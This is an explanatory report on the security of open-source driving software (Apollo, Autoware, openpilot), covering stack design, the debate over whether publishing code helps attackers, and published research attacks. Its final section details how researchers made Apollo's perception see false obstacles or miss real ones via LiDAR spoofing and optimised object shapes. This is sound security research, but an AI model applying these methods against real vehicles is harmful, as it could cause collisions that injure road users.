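# Security of Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software: Outside Attack Research, Published Defences and the Effect of Openness on Robustness

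## What an open driving stack is and how it can be attacked

A driving stack is the full set of programs that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla keep theirs closed, but the Chinese technology company Baidu publishes Apollo, the Autoware Foundation publishes Autoware, and the small American firm comma.ai publishes openpilot. These three are open stacks, meaning that their licences let anyone read, run and change the source code. Outsiders can therefore attack them without asking permission. Doing so to find flaws before a hostile party does is called red-teaming.

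People disagree about whether this openness makes the cars safer or more exposed to attack. Judging that requires knowing what the code does and how much of a car's behaviour comes from outside the code.

### From a laser pulse to the steering wheel

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane sixty metres ahead of an automated car. The car's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflections, sends out pulses, and some bounce off the van's rear doors. The scanner records these reflections as a small part of a large cloud of points, with no label identifying them as a van. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*, compared how Apollo and Autoware process such data.

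For perception, both stacks run neural networks over the point cloud to detect objects and estimate their position, size and orientation. Cameras add colour and texture and are the only sensors that can read a traffic light, while radar helps at long range. Sensor fusion combines these sources into one estimate of the surroundings.

Localization uses the same laser sweep to work out where the car itself is. Autoware matches the points against a point map recorded earlier. Apollo flattens the points into a view from above before matching them, which saves computation. Each stack combines the result with satellite positioning and motion sensor data through a Kalman filter, a standard method for weighting noisy estimates by their uncertainty.

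Prediction then estimates where every detected object will go. For example, the software has to infer from a few frames that a stopped van will stay where it is. Planning uses the car's position, the objects and their expected movements to produce a trajectory, such as one that slows the car to a halt behind the van. Autoware computes a lane-driving plan and a parking plan in parallel and activates one based on the distance to the destination. Apollo first picks a single scenario and computes only that. Finally, control converts the trajectory into a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting, and a drive-by-wire interface passes these to the car's internal network.

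All these programs run at once and exchange messages through software called middleware. Autoware uses ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, which cuts large messages into packets and reassembles them at the other end. Apollo uses Baidu's own CyberRT, which writes data into a block of memory that other programs read directly. When Jung and colleagues sent data of the size a high-end sensor produces, ROS 2 took about 38 milliseconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels roughly three quarters of a metre. CyberRT took under two microseconds. CyberRT's shared memory can corrupt data if one program writes while another reads, and a ROS 2 network without an enforced security policy may admit an unauthorised program.

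openpilot has a much shorter chain. It uses cameras and no LiDAR, and one learned model covers most of the distance between picture and action. comma's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, describe the driving policy as a small neural network that looks at the last two seconds of video, at five frames a second, and outputs what the car should do. The lane lines and road edges on the driver's screen come from a separate network, and the driving policy does not use them. (The position of the car ahead is an exception, as it serves as a fallback.) So there is no separate planning program in which a reader could look up the rule for lane keeping.

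The device reads speed, steering and cruise-control status from the car and acts through the car's original controllers, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade article about comma. In some car models openpilot controls both steering and speed; in others it only centres the car in its lane, and the factory cruise control does the following and braking. The same flaw could therefore do more harm in one car than in another. A small microcontroller called the panda sits between the device and the car's network and compares each outgoing command with fixed safety limits.

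### Apollo, Autoware and openpilot

The licence information below comes from *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), and the dates come from *A Survey of Open-Source Autonomous Driving Systems and Their Impact on Research* (2025).

| | Apollo | Autoware | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Baidu | Autoware Foundation (begun by Nagoya University and the company Tier IV) | comma.ai |
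| First release | 2017 | 2015 | 2016 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Automation level | 4 | 3–4 | 2 |
| Middleware | CyberRT | ROS 2 | comma's own messaging library |
| Main sensors | LiDAR, cameras, radar | LiDAR, cameras, radar | Cameras |

The levels come from a Society of Automotive Engineers scale that runs from 0, no automation, to 5, a car that drives itself anywhere. Levels 2 and 4 are the relevant ones here. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no driver as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for, such as one district of a city in fair weather. Haque and colleagues put Autoware at Level 3 to 4, while Jung and colleagues put both Autoware and Apollo at Level 4 or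 higher. The difference matters little because Apollo and Autoware are kits, and the level a vehicle reaches depends on what someone builds with them.

The level of automation matters for security. An attack on a Level 2 car can defeat the software and still fail, because an alert driver can press a pedal and take back control. In a Level 4 vehicle there may be nobody to do so.

openpilot is the one of the three that an ordinary person can buy into. The current device, the comma four, costs $999, goes on the windscreen, and works with more than 350 car models. About 30,000 of comma's devices are in use. Apollo and Autoware need a vehicle with a drive-by-wire interface, and in Apollo's case a professional service company has to fit it. Their users are companies and research groups. The 2025 survey found 199 papers, published since 2018, that worked with Apollo, Autoware, openpilot or NVIDIA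 Drive.

### What "open" covers

"Open source" strictly refers only to the source code. A project can also publish or withhold at least four other things, any of which an attacker or defender may need.

All three projects publish source code, but Baidu's release is partial. According to the survey, it includes the core perception and planning modules but not the company's high-definition maps or cloud services. Autoware is the most transparent of the three, according to the same survey, although some of its hardware drivers are proprietary.

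The build system is the set of scripts and dependency lists that turns source code into a running program. Without it, researchers can read the code but not test it. Haque and colleagues needed to compile their own test programs against a real driving stack, which ruled out every commercial system. They chose Autoware partly because anyone can reproduce its build. Apollo comes with ready-made setup containers, and comma's public repositories include the tooling to build and test openpilot.

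The trained weights are the millions of numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its output. An attacker who has them can run the network on their own computer and compute exactly how a change in the image changes the output. Anyone can download openpilot's weights, because comma merges each new driving model into its public repository. The position is less clear for Apollo and Autoware, because the survey's discussion of openness does not cover their weights or training data. For any attack on either stack, it is best to check which model the attackers had.

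The survey's description of openpilot as having "complete openness" is fair for the code but not for the training data. Comma trained the simulator behind its current driving model on 2.5 million minutes of video from customers' cars. It has published far less driving video, and the largest public set holds 100,000 minutes in compressed form. An outsider can therefore run and attack the model but cannot retrain it as comma does.

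Finally, vehicle configuration is everything that ties the software to a particular car, including the format of the steering command, the limits on it and the position of the sensors. comma publishes this too, in the *opendbc* repository, under the MIT licence. The repository contains an interface for controlling steering, gas and brakes. Most cars built since 2016 let a computer operate these because lane keeping and adaptive cruise control require it. Autoware publishes default parameters and launch files. With both Autoware and Apollo, whoever assembles the vehicle sets much of its configuration, so an attack that works on the default settings may not work on that vehicle.

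### Code defects and learned errors

A driving stack can fail because its code contains a mistake or because a neural network learned the wrong thing. These failures need different repairs, and openness helps much more with one than the other.

A missing input check is a typical code defect. Computers represent the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called "not a number" (NaN), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN comes out false. A rule such as "reject the message if the speed is above 30" therefore lets a NaN speed through, and the invalid value is passed on towards the brakes. One extra line of code fixes this. Haque and colleagues counted 2,274 validation checks in Autoware, of which 1,789 compare a value with a range or threshold and only 6 test whether a number is valid. These counts justify a closer look but don't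 prove that Autoware is vulnerable, because a range check written as "accept only if the speed is between 0 and 30" also stops NaN.

A weakness is a kind of defect that someone could exploit, while a vulnerability is a specific defect that an attacker can exploit. Static analysis, which searches code without running it, mostly finds possible vulnerabilities. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs to provoke failures and can confirm that a possible vulnerability is real.

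Learned errors, by contrast, can't be found by reading the code, because no line contains them. Before version 0.11, openpilot's driving models did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway. The fault came from training. comma's older simulator could reproduce only small departures from the recorded speed, so the models were trained on few examples of a car speeding up or slowing down to the speed it should be doing. comma fixed this with a new simulator, itself a neural network with two billion parameters, and a newly trained model.

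That error was unprovoked, but in an adversarial attack someone causes the error deliberately. The attacker computes a pattern, perhaps for a sticker on a stop sign, that makes the network give a wrong answer while a human sees only an odd sticker. Retraining can make such patterns harder to find, but there is no equivalent of the one-line fix. The code around the network still matters a good deal, because it can contain errors that the network will keep making. It can limit how quickly steering commands change, for example, or require one sensor to confirm another, and programmers can read and repair these safeguards.

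### What attackers know and what they achieve

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI parts of driving systems, and sorts the attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target, including its code, model and sensor settings. A black-box attack either uses only behaviour that anyone can observe from outside, or is designed on another model in the hope that it transfers. Gray-box attacks assume partial knowledge, usually without the model's weights. Two thirds of the attacks in the review were white-box and about 9% were black-box. The review only covers papers up to about the end of 2021, but its figures show how heavily this research has relied on inside knowledge. Attackers can download that knowledge for an open stack, whereas researchers who study a closed car have to justify assuming that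 an attacker has it.

The review also sorts attacks by route. An attacker can alter the road scene with a poster or an oddly shaped object; interfere with a sensor directly, for instance by firing a laser at the LiDAR; or get inside the computer and tamper with messages. Only 11% of the attacks took the last route.

Success is harder to define, because an error in one part of the stack, called a component-level effect, may not change what the car does. If an attack makes the camera network miss the stopped van in one frame, the van may still be too far away for the car to need to brake, or the tracking software may carry it over from earlier frames. The attack has a system-level effect if the car hits the van, or brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. Most papers did not show a system-level effect. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the work they reviewed tested the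 behaviour of a whole vehicle, real or simulated. For camera object detection, the most popular target, the figure was 7.4%. A 90% success rate in a paper may mean 90% of frames, and readers cannot work out from that alone how many cars would have crashed.

A filter that stops a known attack may fail against an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned by someone who knows how the defence works. Only three of the eight defence papers in the review tested against adaptive attacks.

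Researchers who find a flaw usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the affected developers first, allow time for a repair, and publish afterwards. This is a little more complicated with an open stack because the repair is public, so anyone who follows the repository can work out what was wrong before every car has the update. Forks, the modified copies that the licence allows anyone to make, may also keep the flaw long after the original project has removed it.

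The most serious safety case for an open stack also involves a fork, though it has nothing to do with attackers. On 21 September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into comma's devices and openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in all five crashes the car ran into a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane; three people died and eleven were injured. In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana, a Toyota equipped with a fork called FrogPilot struck an empty police car that had its warning lights on, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). NHTSA has confirmed that comma's system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, though 汽车商业评论 cautions that a device can be on without driving the car. The regulator has not reached a finding on the cause.

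Driver assistance systems have had trouble with stationary vehicles for years, and Tesla and Ford have faced similar investigations. These are questions of ordinary road safety, which concerns how often a car crashes in normal use, without an attacker. In security, robustness means how well a vehicle keeps driving safely under a stated set of attacks. A low accident rate is weak evidence of robustness because ordinary roads seldom produce the specific pattern that makes a particular network fail, while an attacker can search for it.

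## The argument over whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders

People were arguing about whether to publish security designs long before cars ran on software. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for ciphers in a French military journal. Under the second rule, a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that an army can lose it to the enemy without trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, has to stay secret. Many people handle the system, and sooner or later one of them loses it or talks. Changing the key is then much easier than redesigning the system.

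Cryptographers now widely accept this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A company can follow it without publishing its design, provided its engineers assume that the attacker has a copy.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits cars less neatly than ciphers, because many attacks on driving software don't involve a key. For example, an attacker can put a misleading poster beside the road without logging in to anything. The principle gives a driving company a sensible way to test, which is to assume the attacker knows everything, but it doesn't provide a secret that would protect a car that fails the test.

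### The case for publishing

A second argument for openness comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, whose 1998 essay *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* describes how volunteers built the Linux operating system. His best-known rule, which he named Linus's Law after Linux's creator Linus Torvalds, is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond contrasts a small team that studies its code for months between releases with a crowd that tries every new version within days. He argues that a problem obscure to the small team will be obvious to somebody in the crowd, and that the crowd tends to find and fix problems quickly.

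Publishing code improves security only if competent people read it and look for security flaws, which are different from the crashes and annoyances that users normally complain about. Those people then have to tell the developers what they find, the developers have to write a repair that works, and users have to install it.

The argument that publishing code helps defenders relies on people reading it, which is doubtful. The security specialist Bruce Schneier pointed out in 1999, and again in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020), that publishing code does not make anyone examine it. He cited research by the code-hosting company GitHub in which vulnerabilities went undetected for four years on average. Datamation's *The myth of open source security* describes an extreme case, the mailing-list program Mailman, whose users all apparently assumed that somebody else had checked it for security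 when nobody had.

Hoepman and Jacobs (2007), in *Increased Security Through Open Source*, argue for publishing code on grounds that depend less on many people reading it. A customer who has the source can hire an independent expert to judge how safe a program is, instead of trusting the seller or paying for a formal evaluation, which is rare and covers only one version. The customer can also repair a flaw without waiting for the developer, which matters most when the developer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product. Programmers who know that strangers will read their code also have a reason to write it more carefully.

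### The case for secrecy

The case against publishing code starts with the work it saves attackers. A missing check is easier to find by reading the source than by trial and error on a finished product. Attackers also have a stronger motive to read the code than volunteers do, and they need only one usable flaw, whereas defenders have to deal with all of them.

Public repairs also reveal flaws, sometimes weeks or months before the developers announce them, which leaves users who haven't updated worse off than before the repair. Rescorla raised a more general doubt about repairs in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). His data could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, repairing one flaw barely reduces the number left to find, while everyone who hasn't installed the repair becomes easier to attack.

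Hoepman and Jacobs accept part of this. They use "security" for the number and severity of a program's vulnerabilities and "exposure" for the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the source adds no bugs, so security stays the same on the day of publication. Exposure goes up because the existing bugs are easier to see. They expect the extra exposure to be brief and the long-run gain in security to outweigh it.

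They also doubt that secrecy lasts. Source code for Diebold voting machines ended up on the internet, and researchers who read it found serious programming errors. When part of the source code for Microsoft's Windows NT leaked, someone published an attack based on it within days. Even without a leak, attackers can use tools to take apart the compiled program. Attackers do need only one flaw, but this applies to closed programs too.

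Neither list of arguments has numbers in it, so it's hard to tell which effects are large.

### Anderson's symmetry result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, analysed the question mathematically. He treated an attacker as another tester, who differs from the others only in what he does with the flaws he finds. This let Anderson use existing theory about how software becomes more reliable with testing.

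Suppose a program contains many flaws, and random testing triggers each one at its own hourly rate ε. A flaw with ε = 0.1 turns up about once in ten hours. If developers remove each flaw as soon as a test triggers it, the chance that a flaw survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt), so obvious flaws tend to be removed earlier than obscure ones.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures in the next hour. A flaw that causes failures at rate ε contributes ε × e^(−εt), which is its rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there after t hours. This contribution can't exceed about 0.37/t, because developers have probably already removed the flaw if ε is high, and the flaw rarely causes a failure if ε is low.

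To get the total, Anderson needs to know how many flaws there are of each kind. He argues that in large, well-tested programs the density of flaws at rate ε is about K/ε. In other words, there are roughly as many flaws that show up once in 10 to 100 hours as flaws that show up once in 100 to 1,000 hours. Adding up all the contributions gives

∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

with the integral running from zero to infinity. K stands for the initial quality of the code, and a low K is good. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate, which is slow progress. It matches a rule that safety engineers already knew: a system that should run 100,000 hours between failures needs at least 100,000 hours of testing.

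If K = 10 and t = 1,000 hours, the failure rate is 10/1,000 = 0.01 per hour, so an attacker who starts searching should find a way in after about 100 hours.

Now suppose the source is secret, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find for both testers and attackers. If λ = 5, the testers' 1,000 hours achieve as much as 200 hours with the source. An attacker who could read the source would then break in at a rate of 10/200 = 0.05 per hour. Without the source, the attacker works at a fifth of that speed, so the rate is 0.05/5 = 0.01 per hour. In symbols, the rate is K/(t/λ) divided by λ, which equals K/t whatever the value of λ.

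Secrecy leaves more flaws in the program but makes each one harder to find, and the two effects cancel out. Publishing the code has the opposite effects, which also cancel out.

Some readers took this to mean that openness makes no difference in practice. Anderson rejected that reading in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue on average. Governments raised very different sums from selling radio spectrum under slightly different rules because the theorem's conditions did not hold. Such a theorem is useful mainly as a list of conditions to check. Anderson's result assumes that the program has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once.

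### When secrecy slows only the attackers

The cancellation depends on secrecy slowing both sides equally, but a company that keeps its source private doesn't hide it from its own staff. If all 1,000 hours of testing come from insiders who can read the code, secrecy slows only the attacker. The failure rate falls to K/(λt) = 10/5,000 = 0.002 per hour, so the attacker needs about 500 hours instead of 100.

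Anderson thought the advantage would usually fade in this case, because commercial software goes out to perhaps tens of thousands of trial users without the source code, and their testing soon far exceeds that of a few dozen insiders. A company that did most of its security testing in-house would keep the advantage longer.

Anderson's model can be extended to show when an open project would have a lower failure rate than the closed one, though this extension does not appear in his papers. Publishing the code brings attackers up to full speed but also attracts outside testers. If the outsiders multiply the effective testing by m, the failure rate is K/(mt), which is lower than the closed rate of K/(λt) only if m is greater than λ. With λ = 5, the closed system's rate is 0.002 per hour. The open project's rate is 0.0033 with three times the testing and 0.001 with ten times.

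Only testing that leads to repairs counts towards m. Suppose outsiders add 9,000 hours to the original 1,000, but the developers act on only a third of what they report. The effective total is then roughly 4,000 hours, so m is about 4 and the closed system is still more secure. The other reports may do harm, because attackers can read about flaws that nobody has repaired.

The initial quality K may also differ between the two systems. Anderson mentions the common belief that open projects start with better code, partly because programmers know others will read it. If publishing halved K from 10 to 5, the open project would need an m of only 2.5.

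Anderson quotes an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems, but the value depends on the tools available at the time. According to the university course notes *Open-Source Security*, programs that generate test inputs worked better with the source code until someone built versions that did as well with only the compiled code. AI-assisted searching could change λ again.

Developers also have reasons not to fix flaws. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing internally about which department was to blame. According to an older study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time someone reported them. Publication puts pressure on reluctant companies to fix flaws, which is an argument for openness, although open projects can ignore reports too.

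Flaws are often related, which violates the independence condition. Banks used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and hardly anyone outside the payment industry examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective by 2005. The earlier lack of published attacks had given the banks very little evidence that the processors were secure, because nobody hostile had been testing them.

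Anderson's most discouraging example applies to both open and closed systems. In it, a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours on average to show up. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about one in a thousand. More testers improve those odds only slightly.

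### Studies of ordinary software

The model predicts that a program gets safer with age, but slowly. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers put security first. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and searched old versions of the code to find when each one had entered it. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period.

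Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, which contradicts the constant rate that Rescorla could not rule out. The decline was slow, since half of the original flaws that people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models, and only Musa's logarithmic model was acceptable. Its rate falls roughly as one over time, much like Anderson's K/t. The study did not measure how long flaws last in driving code.

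The study can't show that openness caused the improvement, because it had no closed system for comparison. The number of hours people spent searching for flaws is also unknown, so reports could have fallen because the flaws were running out or because fewer people were looking.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (2022), Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from nine years of the Firefox web browser. In both programs, known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time. Newly written code was no safer than before, so the improvement came from repairing old code.

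Shi and colleagues compared the first nine years of vulnerability records for Firefox and OpenBSD and found nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code in Firefox. Both programs are open source, so openness cannot explain the difference. A browser must process whatever a website sends it, and attackers could exploit almost all of the Firefox flaws remotely. OpenBSD's developers had audited all of their code by hand. Differences like these could easily hide any effect of openness.

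In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared 17 widely used products, eight open-source and nine closed-source. He matched them by purpose, pairing Firefox with Internet Explorer and the Apache web server with Microsoft's. The median share of published vulnerabilities that were unpatched was 17.6% for the open-source products and 30.4% for the closed-source ones. Vulnerabilities in the open-source products were also somewhat less severe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

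Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open. Microsoft had left 4% of the flaws in its Office 2003 programs unrepaired, but 65% of those in its email program Outlook Express. None of the open products had nearly as high a share of unrepaired flaws as Outlook Express. With only 17 products, though, the study would probably have missed a moderate difference between open and closed software, so its failure to find a clear advantage for either does not show that they are equal.

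These studies concern flaws and repairs, but Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks, and his 2010 results support keeping code secret. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he analysed two years of logs from intrusion detection systems, which raise an alert when network traffic resembles a known attack. The logs held 400 million alerts from 960 clients of one security company. Attempts to exploit flaws in open-source products began about three days sooner than attempts on closed products, and their overall penetration rate was about 50% higher.

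Dave Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, objected that one widely exploited bug in the blogging software WordPress could skew the result. He also noted that Microsoft often releases many fixes on one day. An attacker needs to exploit only one of the flaws in a bundle, and the rest then look safe. Open projects tend to release fixes one at a time. The logs also left out attacks on flaws not yet made public.

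These are good objections, particularly the one about bundles, which offers another explanation for the same pattern. Still, Ransbotham's result is what one would expect if published code and repairs save attackers some work, though it doesn't show how many of the attempts succeeded.

### Why counting vulnerabilities misleads

The number of known vulnerabilities in a product depends heavily on how hard people look for them, so comparing these counts does not settle whether publishing code helps attackers or defenders. After the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL became public in 2014, its developers tripled their pace of work and simplified the code. By the end of 2016 they and others had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, which would have made OpenSSL seem to be getting worse to anyone judging by the count.

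Developers can also make the count of reported flaws misleadingly low by repairing some quietly or announcing several as one. OpenBSD's team repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them before version 2.2, which is one reason Ozment and Schechter's study starts later. A company that keeps its code closed can do this more easily because outsiders can't read its changes.

Even an accurate count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were repaired or used in attacks. In Schryen's data, Firefox 2 had more published vulnerabilities than Internet Explorer 7 (167 against 74) but fewer that were unrepaired (34 against 49). Many vulnerabilities also never lead to an attack. Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often* reports an analysis by the security company RiskSense, which found working attack code for 89 (3.3%) of 2,694 vulnerabilities in 54 open-source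 projects. In the most heavily targeted projects, the share was at least 10%.

The number of flaws is an even weaker measure of risk in a car, because a flaw in the program that draws the driver's display counts the same as a flaw in the one that sends braking commands.

### Which assumptions fail for cars

Anderson's model assumes that developers repair a flaw as soon as someone finds it, and that only one copy needs repair. But open driving software also exists in downstream copies, such as the fork FrogPilot or a version of Autoware that a shuttle company maintains.

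The model can give a rough idea of the problem. Suppose someone copies a program with K = 10 after 1,000 hours of testing and never updates the copy, while the original project goes on to 2,000 hours. The original's failure rate halves to 0.005 per hour, and its developers find and repair about seven flaws (the sum of K/t over the second thousand hours, or 10 × ln 2). All seven are still in the copy, and the project's public history shows where they are. An attacker searching the copy from scratch would need about 100 hours to find a flaw, but one who reads the history may need to search very little.

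An old downstream copy of open-source software may not be vulnerable to a published flaw, because it may predate the code that contains the flaw. Its maintainers can also apply the public repair themselves, whereas a customer with an outdated closed program depends on the vendor. Closed repairs can also reveal flaws, because an attacker can compare the compiled program before and after the repair, though this takes more work than reading a commented change in a public repository. Whether downstream copies make openness a net loss for security therefore depends on how quickly their maintainers apply repairs.

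Vehicles may also receive repairs late when their software comes straight from the original project. Shi and colleagues could measure only when developers released a repair, and noted that a user may install it much later. A company running vehicles on Autoware or Apollo has good reason to wait, because a change to the braking code could introduce a new fault and the company has to retest the vehicle first. Until the company installs the repair, its vehicles still have a publicly known flaw.

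Hoepman and Jacobs limited their argument to general-purpose computers and warned that other considerations may apply to embedded systems, where the software is often hard to update. Their conclusion depends on the period of extra exposure being short. The damage from a single successful attack also matters more in a car, because a collision cannot be undone the way a broken office computer can be restored from a backup.

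The model fits neural networks even less well. It is based on a stock of separate flaws that shrinks as developers remove them. A neural network has no such stock, because retraining against one adversarial pattern may leave many similar ones effective. Outsiders can therefore spend thousands of hours finding such patterns and add very little to m.

Retraining can also make earlier testing less useful. When a developer replaces the whole network, as comma did with openpilot 0.11, old attacks may stop working and new ones may appear. Researchers can learn little about the new network from attacks on the old one, unless the same attacks work on both.

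When the weights are secret, attackers have to use black-box methods. The value of λ for a learned model therefore depends on how well those methods work, and cannot be inferred from Anderson's range of 3 to 5.

Anderson's model fits the ordinary code around the network much better. Outside testing of that code counts towards m if the developers act on the findings.

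## Apollo: an object that both camera and LiDAR miss

Between 2019 and 2021, overlapping groups of researchers attacked Apollo's perception software in three papers, two of which had co-authors at Baidu Research. They could compute their attacks exactly because Baidu publishes Apollo's trained networks along with its code. Baidu does not publish the data it trained those networks on, which hindered the researchers' work on defences more than their attacks.

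### False points and a hidden box

A LiDAR records a false point if a laser pulse from another source arrives while it is measuring reflections. Earlier researchers had shown this on the sensor alone. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such points could make Apollo brake for an obstacle that wasn't there.

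The attack failed at first. The team replayed known spoofing patterns, injected false points at 100 angles around the car and tried 100 random shapes, but Apollo reported no false obstacle in any of these tests. Their equipment could reliably place only about 60 points, all within a narrow angle, whereas a real car at close range can return as many as a thousand.

They then studied how Apollo processes the points. The software divides the road, seen from above, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as the number of points and the height of the highest one. A neural network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Ordinary code discards cells below 0.5, groups the rest into objects, and drops any object whose average confidence is below 0.1. The researchers therefore knew which outputs the false points had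 to raise, and because they had the network itself, they could calculate where to put the points. With 60 points, the attack now succeeded in about 75% of frames. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attribute that figure to Apollo 2.5, then the newest version.

Baidu had also published a 30-second LiDAR recording from roads in Sunnyvale, California, and a tool that replays such recordings through Apollo. In the replay, a false obstacle made Apollo plan a stop from 43 km/h within one second. Another kept a car standing at a traffic light after the light turned green. Apollo can drive round a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs 15 metres of room, and the false obstacle was closer than that. The team fired its laser only indoors and added the resulting points to the recordings, so these results don't show that anyone could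 hit the sensor of a moving car.

Access to the code also helped the researchers find out why so few points were enough. One successful attack used 20 false points, but Apollo reported an object made of 283 points. Most of the rest were ordinary reflections from the road. The software had merged them with the false points because flattening the scene into a grid loses information about height. Cao, Zhou and colleagues recommended filtering out the ground before building the grid. Programmers could make that change without retraining the network, although it would remove only one cause.

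In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues tried to hide a real object instead. Their method, LiDAR-Adv, starts with a cube and changes its shape until Apollo 2.0 no longer detects it. When they used the network's internal calculations to guide the changes, a 50 cm object escaped detection in 32 of 45 placements (71%) and a 75 cm object in 23 of 45 (51%). They also made random changes and kept those that lowered Apollo's confidence, which worked in 28 placements (62%) for the 50 cm object and 16 (36%) for the 75 cm object. They called this second approach a black-box attack, but they had to run the software hundreds of times and read its confidence scores.

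The team then 3D-printed one of the objects, put it on a road and drove past with a LiDAR. Apollo's software missed it in all 36 frames. It also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18 frames, so small boxes were hard for it to detect even without an attack.

### The assumption behind sensor fusion

Both attacks affected only the LiDAR. Cao, Zhou and colleagues had suggested sensor fusion as a defence, and many other researchers agreed. If a laser disrupts the LiDAR, the camera should still show an empty road. As long as one sensor is correct, a fusion method can in principle rely on it.

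Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested whether an attacker could defeat both sensors at once by changing an object's shape. They chose shape because changing it alters both the pixels in the camera image and the positions of the LiDAR points. Stickers and paint change an object's colour, which hardly affects a LiDAR. Lasers can affect cameras too, but nobody had shown that they could reliably mislead a camera's detection network. Using a separate attack for each sensor would mean coordinating the two.

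Their method, called MSF-ADV, starts with a digital model of an ordinary object such as a traffic cone, whose surface is a mesh of connected points. A program calculates how the cone would appear to the camera and the LiDAR on a particular road, runs both detection networks, and adds up three quantities:

camera confidence + LiDAR confidence + w × roughness

The two confidences are the networks' scores for whether an object is present. The roughness term keeps the surface inconspicuous and smooth enough to print, and w sets the weight of that term. The program then moves the mesh points slightly to reduce the total and repeats the process. No point may move more than 2 cm along any axis. The program averages the result over many distances and angles so that the shape works as the car approaches.

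To work out how to move the points, the program needs a gradient, which gives the direction of movement that lowers the total fastest. Calculating it requires tracing the effect of a tiny movement through every step from the cone's surface to the networks' output. Computer graphics already had ways to do this for the simulated camera and LiDAR. Apollo's grid was harder because it counts a LiDAR point as either inside a cell or outside it. In a cell one unit wide, a point counts as 1 whether it is 0.3 or 0.4 units from the centre, but as 0 once it is past 0.5. Small movements usually don't change the count, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

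The researchers replaced the sudden jump with a smooth approximation. Standard interpolation was too inaccurate. For a point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 units from a cell's centre along the three axes, it gave (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.504, although the point is inside the cell and should count as 1. A steeper S-shaped curve gave 1.0 and still provided a usable gradient. In a check on 20 scenes, making this curve ten times gentler cut the success rate from 100% to 75%, and making it ten times steeper cut the rate to 60%.

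Apollo and Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of Autoware, used written rules to combine the results of separate camera and LiDAR networks. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, since no such rule can recover an object that neither network detected. They did not try to exploit particular rules.

### How often the altered objects escaped detection

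The researchers tested four combinations of networks, pairing LiDAR networks from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5 with camera networks from Apollo 5.5 and Autoware.AI. They inserted a cone, a bench or a child's toy car into 100 scenes from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. They usually placed the object seven metres ahead of the car, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. They used only scenes in which the software detected the unaltered object.

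Both networks missed the altered cone and bench in every scene. For the toy car, the attack's success rate ranged from 91% against the two Apollo 5.5 networks to 97% against the Apollo 2.5 LiDAR network combined with Autoware.AI's camera network. Random dents of similar size hid a cone in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone does not explain the result.

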